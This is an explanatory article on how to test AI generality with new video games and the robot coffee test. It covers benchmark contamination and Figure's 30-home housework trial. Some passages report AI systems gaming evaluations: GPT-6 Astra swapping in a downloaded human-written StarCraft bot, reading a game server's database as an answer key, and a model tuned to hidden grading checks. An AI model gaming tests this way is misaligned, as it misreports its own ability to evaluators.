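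Commenters on Manifold found several other gaps in Alexander's conditions. One asked whether the AI has to play in real time, and thought it should. Another pointed out that a seven-year-old and an adult with thousands of hours in similar games could both be called amateurs. They also disagreed about the harness, because it could supply a list of enemy positions instead of a picture, or even include an aimbot, software that aims the player's gun automatically. With a harness like that, the programmers would have solved much of a shooter themselves. Alexander's limit of a few days restricts this work but doesn't rule it out.

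### What is in a random sample of Steam?

A random sample of games would probably include few like Elden Ring because such games are rare, though random selection seems fairest because nobody can pick the easy ones. If one in 200 games on Steam were that large, a random sample of 50 would contain none about 78% of the time. Under Alexander's rules, the AI could fail every large game in the sample and still pass if it managed more than half of the games overall. One commenter suspected that about half of Steam consists of visual novels "with no real gameplay". That is surely an exaggeration, but a pass on a sample with many such games would be unimpressive.

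Steam's catalogue has also changed a lot since 2020. In *2026 Has Already Seen More Games Added To Steam*, Walker (2026) reported in October that the year's releases had already passed the total for 2025 and would reach about 24,000 by the end of the year. In *'Shame on Developers Who Use It'*, McFerran (2026) reported that almost half of the games released in October used generative AI, compared with 1.7% in January 2024. Using AI doesn't make a game small or bad, but a sample of this year's releases is a different test from a sample of what Steam sold in 2020. People comparing results from different years would therefore need to know when the testers drew their games.

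Around 2,000 new games come out each month, which gives testers a supply that no existing model can have been trained on. None of the four versions requires it, but a reasonable compromise would be to sort new releases by length and genre and draw some at random from each group, so that every sample includes a few very large games.

Togelius's top 100 avoids the problem of tiny games but makes it harder to meet the requirement that the model has never trained on the game, because popular games attract guides within days. Some of the most popular games on Steam are also contests between players with no ending, so it isn't clear what winning them would mean. Popular Science raises a related difficulty with Red Dead Redemption, an open-world western. Its missions have definite goals, such as stealing a horse, but much of the point of the game is to live as a morally troubled outlaw, which isn't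 something a player can win.

### Why Togelius thinks current methods fall short

Togelius and his co-authors write that general video game playing is a challenge "we are nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting". *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, a summary from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering, gives their reasons for each of the main methods in turn.

Agents trained by reinforcement learning overfit to the situations they practised on, and changing the colours or moving things about on the screen can make them useless. Planning systems, like those for chess and Go, are more general because they work out moves by simulation instead of relying on past practice. But they need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide, and CadiaPlayer would have had the same trouble. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of text but, the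 paper argues, not on sequences of game states and actions. When they have done well at a famous game, they have often relied on an elaborate harness built for that game, and their performance drops sharply without it.

The last part of the argument is that designers make games for people, who already have years of experience with objects, gravity, doors and other people's intentions. A person who sees a ladder in a new game doesn't have to learn what it is for. Popular Science gives the authors' example of a model that can jump between blocks in Minecraft without understanding what jumping means.

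The objection to planning looks solid for a game like Elden Ring, at least while the agent sees only the screen. The objection to language models is weaker because it is mainly about their training data, which developers can change. The authors describe coding as a kind of game, with clear rules and quick feedback from tests, and say that AI systems have mastered it because they trained on it so extensively. If so, extensive training might be enough for video games too, with no new architecture. The authors could reply that their test forbids training on the games in question. The question would then be whether skill from thousands of other games carries over to a new one, and the argument about coding doesn't settle that.

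The claim "not even seriously attempting" is also hard to accept as it stands. Google DeepMind (2026) says SIMA, its game-playing agent, is meant to find out whether AI can understand and interact with any game world as a person would. SIMA sees what a player would see and uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. This is a serious attempt at a large part of the problem, though it isn't the same as learning to win 100 games as quickly as a person would.

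Togelius updated a long-running game benchmark to test language models, and said in an interview for NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* that they all failed and "absolutely suck". He found it paradoxical that the same models can write a playable game from a single prompt. This is less paradoxical if coding is itself a kind of game, and one of the few they have practised. His verdict applies only to the models he tested, so it could go out of date quickly.

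### Which games should count, and how much?

A test on many games has to combine the results into one score, so somebody must decide how much each game counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the most general answer in 2007. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, explain it and adapt it to games. Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ as

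$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu(\pi)$$

Here $\mu$ is an environment, a world with rules for giving rewards, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could run. $V_\mu(\pi)$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every additional bit, so an environment that takes 20 bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much as one that takes 10. The formula defines an agent's intelligence as how well it does across all these environments, with simple ones counting most.

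Some unequal weighting is unavoidable, because giving infinitely many environments the same positive weight would make the total infinite. But Elden Ring takes up tens of gigabytes, and even if the shortest program that reproduced it were only one megabyte, or about eight million bits, this weighting would give it a weight of $2^{-8{,}000{,}000}$. An agent could therefore fail Elden Ring completely without any noticeable effect on its universal intelligence.

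No one can calculate the score either, because finding the shortest program for an environment would mean checking every shorter program, and some of those run forever, with no general way to tell in advance which. Schaul and colleagues also object that the definition ignores time. Two agents that choose the same actions get the same score, even if one takes a billion years to choose.

Their solution begins with the environments. They restrict the set to games, written in a description language that deliberately favours the sort of thing games contain. If the language already has words for walls, enemies and missiles, a simple shooter takes only a few lines and gets a respectable weight. They also replace the incomputable $K$ with

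$$K(\mu) = l(\mu) + \log \tau(\mu)$$

where $l(\mu)$ is the length of the description that the testers actually have, whether or not it's the shortest, and $\tau(\mu)$ is the time a computer needs to run one episode of the game. With logarithms to base 2, a game that takes twice as long to run counts half as much.

There are still far too many games to play them all, so the testers take a sample $\hat{E}$, in which each game's chance of selection is proportional to $2^{-K(\mu)}$. The estimate is then a plain average:

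$$\hat{\Upsilon}(\pi) = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|} \sum_{\mu \in \hat{E}} V_{\mu,T}(\pi)$$

The formula no longer includes the weights because the sampling already applies them. $T$ is the agent's time limit. Testers can stop at any time, and the estimate gets more accurate the longer they continue, although halving the typical error takes about four times as many games. This takes little time when a game lasts a minute, but with 50-hour games, a sample of 100 takes 5,000 hours of play for every system tested, plus the human players' time.

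The sampling still favours short descriptions, so it would almost never select anything like Elden Ring, with its enormous map and many hours of hand-made detail. In *AI GameStore*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) instead propose an ideal test that covers all the games humans could design for other humans, weighted by how likely people are to create and spread each one. They point out that a universal weighting would put most of the weight on games that nobody would ever build or enjoy. Elden Ring, which has sold extremely well, would count for a lot under their weighting. Togelius's top 100 is a crude version of the same idea, since it counts each of the hundred games equally and excludes all others.

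This weighting makes the test less general than Legg and Hutter's measure. A machine with a very different kind of mind might do badly at human games because they suit human eyes, hands and common sense. That seems acceptable for a test of whether a machine can do what people do.

Ying and colleagues also list the practical obstacles to using commercial games: copyright, the variety of engines and operating systems, privacy rules for recordings of human players, the slowness of AI models in real-time games, and AI developers not disclosing their training data. To get around these obstacles, they have a language model write simplified versions of popular games, which people then test and correct. This takes about half an hour per game. But they only keep games that someone can reasonably play within a few minutes, which excludes games like Elden Ring. A studio needs years to make a game of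 that size, so nobody is likely to build one just for a benchmark. Testers would have to use a commercial game and start as soon as it came out.

### How long may the machine practise?

Averaging an agent's score over all attempts penalises early experimentation, so it favours timid play. Scoring the improvement from early attempts to later ones lets an agent cheat by playing badly on purpose at first. To avoid both problems, Schaul and colleagues split the time limit into a learning phase, in which rewards don't count, and an evaluation phase. The agent decides when to switch and can't go back. The game then restarts from the beginning, and the agent's score is its average over completed episodes in the evaluation phase. An agent that never switches gets zero.

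An unscored learning phase would suit Elden Ring quite well, because dying to a boss 30 times is a normal way to learn the fight and shouldn't lower the score. But people usually finish a game of this size only once, so they learn the game and perform in the same 50 hours. An agent that restarts after the learning phase is on its second playthrough and already knows where everything is. For a fair comparison, the human players would have to restart as well, which could nearly double the time they need.

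The testers must also invent a score, since Elden Ring doesn't have one. A rune count would be easy to inflate, because an agent could collect runes by killing the same weak enemies repeatedly. Counting the different major bosses it has beaten would be harder to inflate, but would give no credit for exploration, even if exploring makes the next boss beatable.

The testers would also have to decide whether the game pauses while the agent thinks. Schaul and colleagues prefer it to keep running, which naturally penalizes slow agents. If a model needed ten seconds per response, its character would spend most of a boss fight standing still. If the game pauses instead, one decision per second over 50 hours of play comes to 180,000 decisions, and at ten seconds each the model would need about three weeks. The game's clock would still show 50 hours, the same playing time as a person's.

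## Why are these tests hard to cheat, and how can a pass still mislead?

Testing robots in strangers' kitchens, or AI systems on newly released games, is slow and expensive. An exam with a fixed list of questions costs very little to run, and every system gets the same questions. But fixed lists become less useful as tests over time, and there is good evidence that this now happens quickly.

### How a fixed set of questions wears out

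The crudest problem is that the test's questions and answers end up in the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Researchers gave it one problem from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. The model wrote an answer, then continued with the next four problems in order, including the official solutions and a typo ("examble") from the original. None of that text was in its input. Over many such runs, it reproduced 96% of HumanEval and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, with the answers. A DeepSeek model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

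The researchers then recalculated each model's scores with the leaked questions marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85 to 69, which moved it from first to last among four models. The model could presumably have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them, so 69 is better read as a lower bound.

Removing the exact questions from the training data isn't enough, because reworded versions help too. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3. For every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, they found at least one training example with essentially the same content in different words. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they found.

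They also trained the model on reworded copies of half the questions in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning about short stories. Its accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the other half. It didn't improve on TrueDetective, a separate set of mysteries. The model had apparently got better at MuSR without getting better at mysteries in general, although TrueDetective is a weak check because the model did little better than guessing on it.

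Developers can also tune a model to a test without using its questions, for example by training on the answer format or guessing what the grader rewards. The MaxxBench benchmark tests for this by making small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks, such as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 84% of the original tasks and 68% of the changed ones. Some of the changed tasks may be harder, but another benchmark provides more direct evidence about the same model. One of its tasks asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it included all four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checks.

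All this is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) applies the law to AI benchmarks and cites a comparison in which some models did up to 8% worse on a newly written version of a school maths test than on the original.

New questions help only for a while. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), copies of a new benchmark spread so quickly through code repositories and forums that developers struggle to keep them out of the next round of training data. Such contamination is also hard to detect afterwards. A review of 55 studies, cited in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), concluded that no detection method is consistently reliable. A high score may well have been achieved without contamination, but outsiders can rarely be sure.

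### What a fresh home or game changes

The coffee test is hard to cheat in an unseen home because nobody has written down how to make coffee there, including where the filters are kept and whether the machine's switch has to be held down. A company could learn these details by visiting beforehand, but not if the testers pick the address at random that morning. A new video game offers similar protection until players write guides to it.

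Memorised answers also help less than they would in an exam, because the situation changes in response to what the AI does. A robot that knocks over the mug has a new problem to solve, and a boss in Elden Ring responds to where the player is standing. But many old Atari games run identically every time, and an agent can get through one by replaying a memorised sequence of button presses, so testers need a game with some randomness.

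Anyone can also see whether there is a cup of coffee in the living room, so the robot's makers have no hidden grading rules to exploit.

Neither test prevents training on similar tasks, and banning it would be unreasonable, since people also learn to make coffee in other kitchens. But the learning may carry over only as far as it did in Spiesberger's experiment. A robot that has practised making coffee in a thousand kitchens might manage it in a new one and still be unable to make tea there.

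A finished cup of coffee doesn't show who made it or how much help they had, and many misleading passes depend on this.

### Guides in the training data

Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, raised the problem of guides in a talk about AI systems playing Pokémon, *Measuring AGI* (Kamradt, 2025). He enjoyed the demonstrations but didn't think they proved general intelligence, partly because the models had seen a lot of Pokémon material in training. Claude also needed interventions and once got stuck in the same place for three days.

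Kamradt also objected that developers who tested agents on Atari games knew in advance which games they would use, so they could build their own understanding of those games into the agents. Some of the intelligence behind the scores therefore belonged to the developers. He wanted a test of 100 games that neither the system nor its developer had ever seen. For ARC-AGI-3, the set of small games that ARC Prize was then building, he said that official scores would come only from private games, played without internet access.

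A harness written for one game has the same fault as those Atari agents. *lmgame-Bench* (2025), which tests models on six well-known games, shows how much a harness can contribute. Without one, 40% of runs by models that could take in images did no better than random play. With one, about 87% of runs beat random play. For puzzle games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, the harness reads the positions from the game's internal data and gives the model a text table with entries like "Box at (2,3)". This is reasonable for comparing how models plan, which is partly why *lmgame-Bench* uses it, but it would remove much of the difficulty from the new-game test. Testers could freeze the harness before the game comes out, so that nobody can adapt it to that game.

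The benchmark also checks for contamination. Its designers thought Tetris, 2048, Candy Crush and Sokoban did not need this check, because these games have too many possible positions for a model to have memorised the ones it meets. They were more worried about Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, a courtroom drama with a script that fans have posted online.

The researchers shuffled the first ten frames of Mario's opening level and asked six models to put them back in order. The best model scored about 31%, compared with 9% for random ordering. Models that scored higher on this task tended to rank higher in the benchmark, but the correlation wasn't statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that visual memory wasn't a major factor.

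Researchers asked 11 models to write out the evidence lists and cross-examinations from the first two cases of Ace Attorney, then measured how close these were in meaning to the real script. Models that came closer usually did better in the game (correlation 0.77). The researchers then replaced names with neutral labels such as "Evidence A", paraphrased the text, told the models to forget what they knew about the game, and made them give reasons for each action. After these changes, the correlation was no longer significant, which the researchers took as a sign that the models now relied on reasoning.

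These checks are sensible, but the conclusions look too strong. The significance levels reported for the second Ace Attorney comparison fit a sample of only six models. Among six models, the correlation was 0.87 before the changes and still 0.62 afterwards. With so few models, even a fairly strong correlation can fail to reach significance, and this limits the Mario result too. A correlation also doesn't prove cheating, since a more capable model might both remember more and reason better.

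Elden Ring's map, bosses and item locations are the same for every player, so it is closer to Ace Attorney than to Tetris. Testers could rename the bosses, but they couldn't easily disguise the map. Even with a new game, the test needs a rule about looking things up during play, since many people finish Elden Ring with a wiki open. If human players may look things up, the machine should be allowed to as well.

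### How GPT-6 Astra played World of Warcraft without the screen

World of Warcraft is an online fantasy game from 2004. *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, October 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had cleared the starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes, without dying and without seeing any frames of the game.

The fullest account is by 克雷西 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (on Astra's blind run through the starting area). A developer used a free program called agent-wow to connect the model to a private server, a copy of the game that enthusiasts run themselves. The program supplied almost no ready-made abilities. It didn't fight, find routes or accept quests for the model. After a single prompt from the developer, Astra built what it needed in three parts:

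- **Perception.** It picked out 28 types of message that the server sends to a player's computer, and wrote a Python script to turn them into a constantly updated model of the world. Where a person would see a boar running up, Astra received the boar's coordinates, direction, speed and health.
- **Quest information.** It read the server's database files, which list each quest's requirements, the order of the quests and the exact places where characters and enemies appear.
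- **Navigation.** It wrote a C++ program that loaded the server's map of walkable ground and calculated routes. In a few places, this map marked the ground as walkable where there should have been a wall, so Astra walked straight through.

Astra finished every quest in the area. It sold junk, switched to better weapons when it found them, and learned new skills from a trainer before entering the last cave, where it completed two quests in one trip. 林 (2026), in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (another report on the run), interpreted this as a sign that Astra tends to look for the structure underneath any system.

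This is very impressive software engineering, especially from a single prompt, but it would hardly count as a version of the new-game test. The server messages carry much of the information a player sees on the screen, but in exact numbers, so the model never had to recognise a boar. The database is a more serious problem because it is effectively an answer key. The developer compared reading it to spending hours on Wowhead, a popular guide site, but a player who consults a guide still has to find the cave on the screen.

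克雷西 also writes that nobody taught Astra to play, and that it worked out for itself to visit the trainer first. Astra may have worked this out, but it is standard advice in a game with more than twenty years of guides, so the model could equally have learned it from them in training. 克雷西 judges that Astra did better than many human beginners, but the account gives no results from beginners under the same conditions.

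A new commercial game wouldn't come with a server database for the agent to read, but PC games store a lot of data on the player's disk. An agent with full access to the computer could search the game's files for item locations or a boss's attack patterns. Testers should therefore run the game on a separate machine and give the agent only the picture, sound and controls.

### The StarCraft bot that somebody else wrote

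An agent with internet access can also use someone else's work to play the game. StarSkirmish is a contest in which language models write programs, or bots, to play the 1998 strategy game StarCraft: Brood War. Kotzer (2026) explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* that each model has an hour to write its bot in C++, and that the bots play as the Protoss faction on one of three maps. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were the top two competitors.

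On 2 October 2026, Astra's bot was struggling against bots written by people. Astra downloaded Stardust, a highly regarded bot that Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had created in 2020, and replaced its own bot with Stardust. Kai McPheeters, who runs the contest, restored Astra's earlier code to avoid contamination and let Astra continue. A few hours later, he said Astra could now beat top-tier bots.

The headline's claim that Astra was frustrated is a guess about the model's inner state, and the story doesn't depend on it. If a system's task is to win and it can download a winning program, downloading one is an effective way to do the task. Spectators could see every match, but somebody had to look at the code to find out who had written the bot. A contest like this also tests whether a model can write a program that plays the game, which is a different ability from playing it, so a strong result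 wouldn't count as a pass in the new-game test even if no rules were broken.

### Pouring the same cup of coffee all day

Anyone watching a robot demonstration should first ask whether a person was controlling the robot. *In groundbreaking first, humanoid robots performed surgery* (Paul, 2026), a Popular Science story, has a headline that suggests the robots worked alone, but its summary line explains that humans helped remotely. The Los Angeles Times describes a humanoid robot from Gatsby, a San Francisco company, that cleaned an American home while an operator in Mexico controlled it. The company was open about this, and nothing is wrong with it as a service, but a robot controlled this way would be worthless as evidence in the coffee test.

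As robots improve, it may become harder to tell their work from a human operator's. Ulrik Hansen, a co-founder of the robot-training company Encord, expects that even capable robots will occasionally need people to take over remotely. If a robot did eleven of the twelve steps of making coffee and a remote operator took over for ten seconds to open the filter basket, the video would probably look as if the robot had done everything itself.

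A video can mislead even when no human operator is controlling the robot. A company can film many attempts and publish only the one that worked. It can also play the video at eight times normal speed, so that a 40-minute attempt appears to take five minutes. Testers can deal with both problems by publishing every attempt uncut, with a clock in view.

Preparation before the camera starts is harder to spot. Figure released a video of its Figure 01 robot putting a capsule into a coffee machine, closing the lid and switching it on. Live Science's *This video of a robot making coffee could signal a huge step* describes the footage as promotional. The coffee news site Sprudge adds that the robot had learned from ten hours of video, and that somebody had to put the cup in the right place and fill the water tank beforehand. The robot performed about two of the twelve steps from the front door to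 the served cup. That was still a real result for a robot that had learned by watching people, but "robot makes coffee" describes both the video and the full test equally well.

The choice of home can make a test easier in the same way. Encord has built a replica of a standard American home, with a furnished living room, kitchen and bathroom, in its test facility in Hayward, California. What makes the replica convenient for collecting data also makes it a poor place to test whether a robot can handle an unfamiliar home. Employees' homes are a little better, but an employee may well know what the robot finds difficult and tidy up accordingly.

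A pass can also mislead if the robot was trained heavily on the chore itself. Fernando Flores, a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, spends all day using mechanical controllers to make a pair of robot arms lift a coffee pot, fill a mug and put the pot back. He checks for spills, empties the mug back into the pot by hand and repeats the task hundreds of times. To add variety, he moves the mug and changes what is on the counter around the coffee maker. Encord charges its clients up to $1,000 per hour for training data.

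A robot trained on this data could pour well in a home it has never seen, because pouring would be one of the most heavily practised movements in its training. The pass would still be genuine, since people also get better at pouring with practice, but this practice doesn't help the robot find the filters. A tester who suspects that a robot has learned only this one chore could change the request at the door and ask for tea, or for coffee in a Thermos flask.

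Flores still often spills, and when he does, he deletes the recording. This is reasonable for training data, which is meant to show the robot good movements. But it may also leave the robot with few examples of recovering from mistakes, and being able to detect a failure and try again greatly improves the chance of getting coffee. In a test, deleting the spills would falsely raise the success rate.

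### What would 30 successes in 30 homes prove?

Suppose the testers avoid all these problems. They draw 30 homes at random, the robot gets one attempt in each, and it makes coffee in all 30. It is tempting to conclude that the robot practically always works, but 30 homes can't show that. If its true success rate across all homes is $p$, the chance of 30 successes in a row is $p^{30}$. To find the lowest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

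$$p^{30} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.905$$

So a robot that fails in nearly one home in ten could still have produced the perfect record. A single failure would lower the bound to about 85%. To show a success rate of at least 95%, the robot would need to succeed in 59 homes without a failure, or 299 for 99%. El Imparcial's *Robots de Figure entraron a 30 casas desconocidas para tender camas* (2026) reports a full success rate of 56% for Figure's test in 30 homes, which involved other chores.

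The calculation also applies only to the kind of home the testers sampled. Results from thirty rented houses around San Francisco can't bound the failure rate in small flats in Naples, where many people use a moka pot.

Running all 300 trials in one home would be misleading, though much cheaper. Suppose a robot always succeeds with a capsule machine and never with anything else, in a city where 60% of homes have one. If the testers choose one home at random, there is a 60% chance that they will see 300 successes out of 300. The robot's success rate across the city would still be 60%, and another thousand trials in that home wouldn't reveal it.

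Real robots are less extreme, but results from the same home still tend to resemble each other because the machine, the lighting and the cupboards stay the same. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a number $\rho$, which runs from 0, when the home makes no difference, to 1, when it decides everything. If there are $N$ trials in total and $m$ in each home, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

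trials in separate homes. The table uses $\rho = 0.5$, which is roughly what we'd see if a robot succeeded 85% of the time in half of all homes and 15% of the time in the other half.

| Homes | Trials in each | Total trials | Worth about this many separate homes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 2 |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 19 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 55 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

With this value of $\rho$, any number of trials in one home gives no more evidence than one trial in each of two homes. Repeated trials do show whether a success in a given kitchen was luck, but a tester who can run more trials should generally run them in more homes. The same is true of games, where beating one new game 30 times is weak evidence that a system can beat the next one.

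### What a report has to state

Kamradt complained that during the Atari years everyone reported performance in their own way and on different scales, which made agents hard to compare. Other people need at least the following information to judge a result in either test.

| What to state | Coffee test | New-game test |
|---|---|---|
| How the testers ensured novelty | Who drew the homes, from what population, and whether anyone visited or scanned them first; how much the robot had practised the chore | The game's release date, when the model's training data ends, and whether the agent could search the web |
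| Harness | Any maps, object lists or ready-made routines | Every input besides picture and sound, any ready-made commands, and when the developers last changed the code |
| Interventions | Every reset, spoken hint and remote takeover, with its length | Every restart, hint or change of prompt by a person |
| Time and cost | Minutes from the doorbell to the served cup; cost of the attempt | Hours of play, hours including pauses for thinking, and the computing bill |
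| Human baseline | Time and success rate of people new to the same homes | Progress of people new to the game, with their experience of similar games |
| All trials | Every home attempted, including those where the robot failed at the door | Every run, including abandoned ones |

Comparing machines with people can be expensive, and some of the data may be unavailable. For the human baseline on an earlier set of ARC puzzles, Kamradt's organisation rented computers in San Diego and tested more than 400 people in person. He would ideally compare machines and people by the energy and training data they use, but companies with closed models don't disclose either, so he accepts cost and the number of actions as substitutes.

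The last row is the hardest for an outsider to check, because unreported failures aren't visible. The testers can make it checkable by announcing, before they begin, how many trials they will run, how they will select the homes or games, and what will count as success. If they announce 30 homes and publish 26 videos, readers can see that four are missing.

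## How well do robots work in homes they have not seen?

By December 2026, no robot had publicly passed any recognisable version of the coffee test, whether Hall's full visit to a stranger's house or the shorter test in a kitchen. The description of Manifold's question about the test includes a statement that no robot has passed it, but that may have been written when the question was created. The betting is better evidence, because a single documented success would settle the question. Traders who knew of one would have pushed the probability close to 100%, and it has stayed far below that.

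Robots make coffee in places their makers know. TechSpot describes Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, preparing an espresso in a kitchen in Mountain View, California. It fills the portafilter, the small basket with a handle that locks into an espresso machine, and presses the grounds flat. Another robot can make coffee in a busy kitchen, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Coffee-making robot breaks new ground for AI machines*. In homes they have never entered, robots have mostly tidied, folded and wiped, and some of these chores now have measured success rates.

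### Figure's 420 attempts in 30 homes

On 17 September 2026, Figure announced Helix 2.5, a model that controls its humanoid robot Figure 03, and published the results of its trial in 30 rented homes. Adcock (2026), the company's chief executive, posted four hours of video from the trial.

The robot had three chores. To tidy a living room, it had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket. For the laundry, it had to fold four towels and put them in a basket. To make a bed, it had to bring two pillows and both upper corners of the quilt to the top third of the mattress, then flatten the quilt. Figure gave no partial credit, so missing even one toy counted as a failure.

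The fullest account of the rules is in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (on Helix 2.5 doing housework in 30 new homes) (박정환, 2026). The robot had one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the quilt, and three minutes for each towel. Before each attempt, people scattered the toys over the floor, sofa and tables, dropped the towels without arranging them and messed up the bedding. The robot used the sofa, bed and folding surface already in each home.

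| Chore | Successes with Helix 2.5 | Rate | Rate without the pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making the bed | 94 of 140 | 67% | 11% |
| Folding four towels | 87 of 140 | 62% | 9% |
| Putting away all the toys | 56 of 140 | 40% | 5% |
| All three | 237 of 420 | 56% | 8% |

The last column comes from a control experiment. Figure trained a second version with the same architecture and the same data on the three chores, but skipped pretraining, the earlier and more general stage in which Helix 2.5 learned from videos of people doing everyday tasks. Figure's chart shows that this version succeeded in 35 of 420 attempts, or 8%, though its text gives the rate as 9%. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026), on the robot's first visits to strangers' homes, reports that the evaluation was blind, which presumably means that the judges didn't know which version was running. The rise from 8% to 56% with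 pretraining is much too large to be luck, so the videos clearly helped.

Toys have the lowest success rate, but they were probably the easiest things to handle. Tidying just involves more of them. If a chore has $k$ items and the robot completes it with probability $s$, its success rate per item is roughly

$$q = s^{1/k}$$

assuming that the items are equally difficult and independent. This gives about 94% per toy (with 14 toys), 89% per towel, and 90% for each of the four pillows and corners. If a robot made coffee in twelve steps at these rates, it would succeed between 24% and 46% of the time. That is probably optimistic, because Figure trained the robot specifically on the three chores, and the twelve steps of making coffee have much less in common than fourteen toys do.

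These rates already include second tries, because the robot could correct itself and retry during the trial as long as it had time left. Its ability to retry therefore doesn't make the 56% less discouraging than it looks, though 爱范儿 suggests it does. 华尔街见闻 reports that when a grasp or fold goes wrong, the robot may step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed before continuing. The trial does show that the robot can recover from some of its own mistakes in a home it doesn't know, which is important in a task with twelve steps.

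In Figure's demonstration video, the robot tidied a room in about a minute and a half but spent more than five minutes on four towels, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) (on the new model's work in 30 unfamiliar homes). A person also handed the robot the basket in that video. Hall's rules for the coffee test forbid all physical help, even help this minor.

### How new were the homes?

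Figure rented the homes itself, rather than having an outsider pick them at random. 爱范儿 doubts that rented homes contain all the mess of daily life, such as Lego on the carpet or a charging cable stuck in the sofa. A robot may not recognize, as a person would at a glance, that the cable doesn't belong in the toy basket.

Adcock and Figure's head of AI, Corey Lynch, emphasised that the robot had succeeded at least once in every home. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the robot made 420 attempts in 30 homes, an average of 14 per home. If it succeeded 56% of the time everywhere, the chance of it failing all 14 attempts in any one home would be about one in 100,000. At least one success in every home is therefore to be expected, unless some homes were nearly impossible for the robot. The result rules out such homes in Figure's sample, but not homes where the robot succeeded in only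 two of 14 attempts.

The same grouping makes the 56% less precise. If the 420 attempts were independent, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be about 5 percentage points. If results within the same home have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, the 420 attempts give only as much information as about 56 attempts in separate homes, and the margin grows to about 13 points. That value of $\rho$ is only an illustration, and estimating the real one would require the results for each home.

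Figure also counts very different failures the same way in its success rate. A towel that lands beside the basket is a failure, and so is a run that a person has to stop for safety. This scoring is strict and sensible, but a household would want to know how often the safety stops happened, which would be the most important number if the robot were handling a kettle of boiling water.

Figure fine-tuned a separate version of the model for each of the three chores. As 박정환 points out, sharing a starting model is different from having one finished model that can do all three. The version that folds towels was not trained to make beds, and making coffee would presumably require a fourth version.

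The toys and towels also may not have been completely new to the robot. Figure's check for overlap covered the data for the three chores, but the pretraining used Index, a huge collection of videos that people record of themselves and upload through an app. Towels of the same make could easily appear there. This seems a minor problem, since people in an unfamiliar house have usually seen similar towels too.

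The amount of practice matters more. 爱范儿 reports that none of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of the pretraining data, but a small share can still be many hours of video. Figure's *Introducing Index* gives an upload rate of 30 minutes of video per second, or 43,200 hours per day, so 1.9% of one day's uploads, before filtering, would be about 800 hours. Hall guessed that a ten-year-old would need a week to learn to make coffee in other people's homes. On Chollet's measure of intelligence, a system scores lower the more experience it needs to learn a skill, so Helix 2.5 looks much less impressive than its success rate suggests.

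极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026) reports that some of Figure's competitors say the model can't generalise at all. That is hard to reconcile with 237 complete successes in homes where Figure had collected no data. But if generalising means doing a chore the robot hasn't practised, the trial gives no evidence either way, because it included no such chore. 爱范儿's writer was disappointed that there were only three chores, and thought that 10 to 12 chores with a success rate of 80% to 90% would make trials with real households more attractive.

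Figure expects more data to help. It trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount, and found that each doubling reduced the model's error in predicting the robot's next movements. Figure could forecast the largest run's error very accurately from the smaller runs. However, these results measure prediction error, not how often the robot finishes a chore, and a robot can predict almost every movement well and still drop the towel. 华尔街见闻 notes that Figure doesn't consider the problem of general-purpose humanoids solved.

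### A hundred homes, then one espresso machine

In April 2025, well before Figure's trial, Physical Intelligence reported robots working in new homes. In a kitchen that didn't appear in the training data, a robot running the company's VLA π0.5 received general instructions to close the cabinets, put things in a drawer, wipe up a spill and put the dishes in the sink. Physical Intelligence considers doing even a simple task correctly in a new setting a bigger challenge in robotics than agility or dexterity.

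The company trained π0.5 on robot recordings and web material together. The recordings included only about 400 hours of mobile robots doing housework, from roughly 100 homes. The web material included image captions, questions about pictures and examples of finding objects in them. The same model chooses the robot's next small step, such as picking up a plate, and then produces the movements for it. Other companies' layered systems divide these two jobs between a planner and a VLA.

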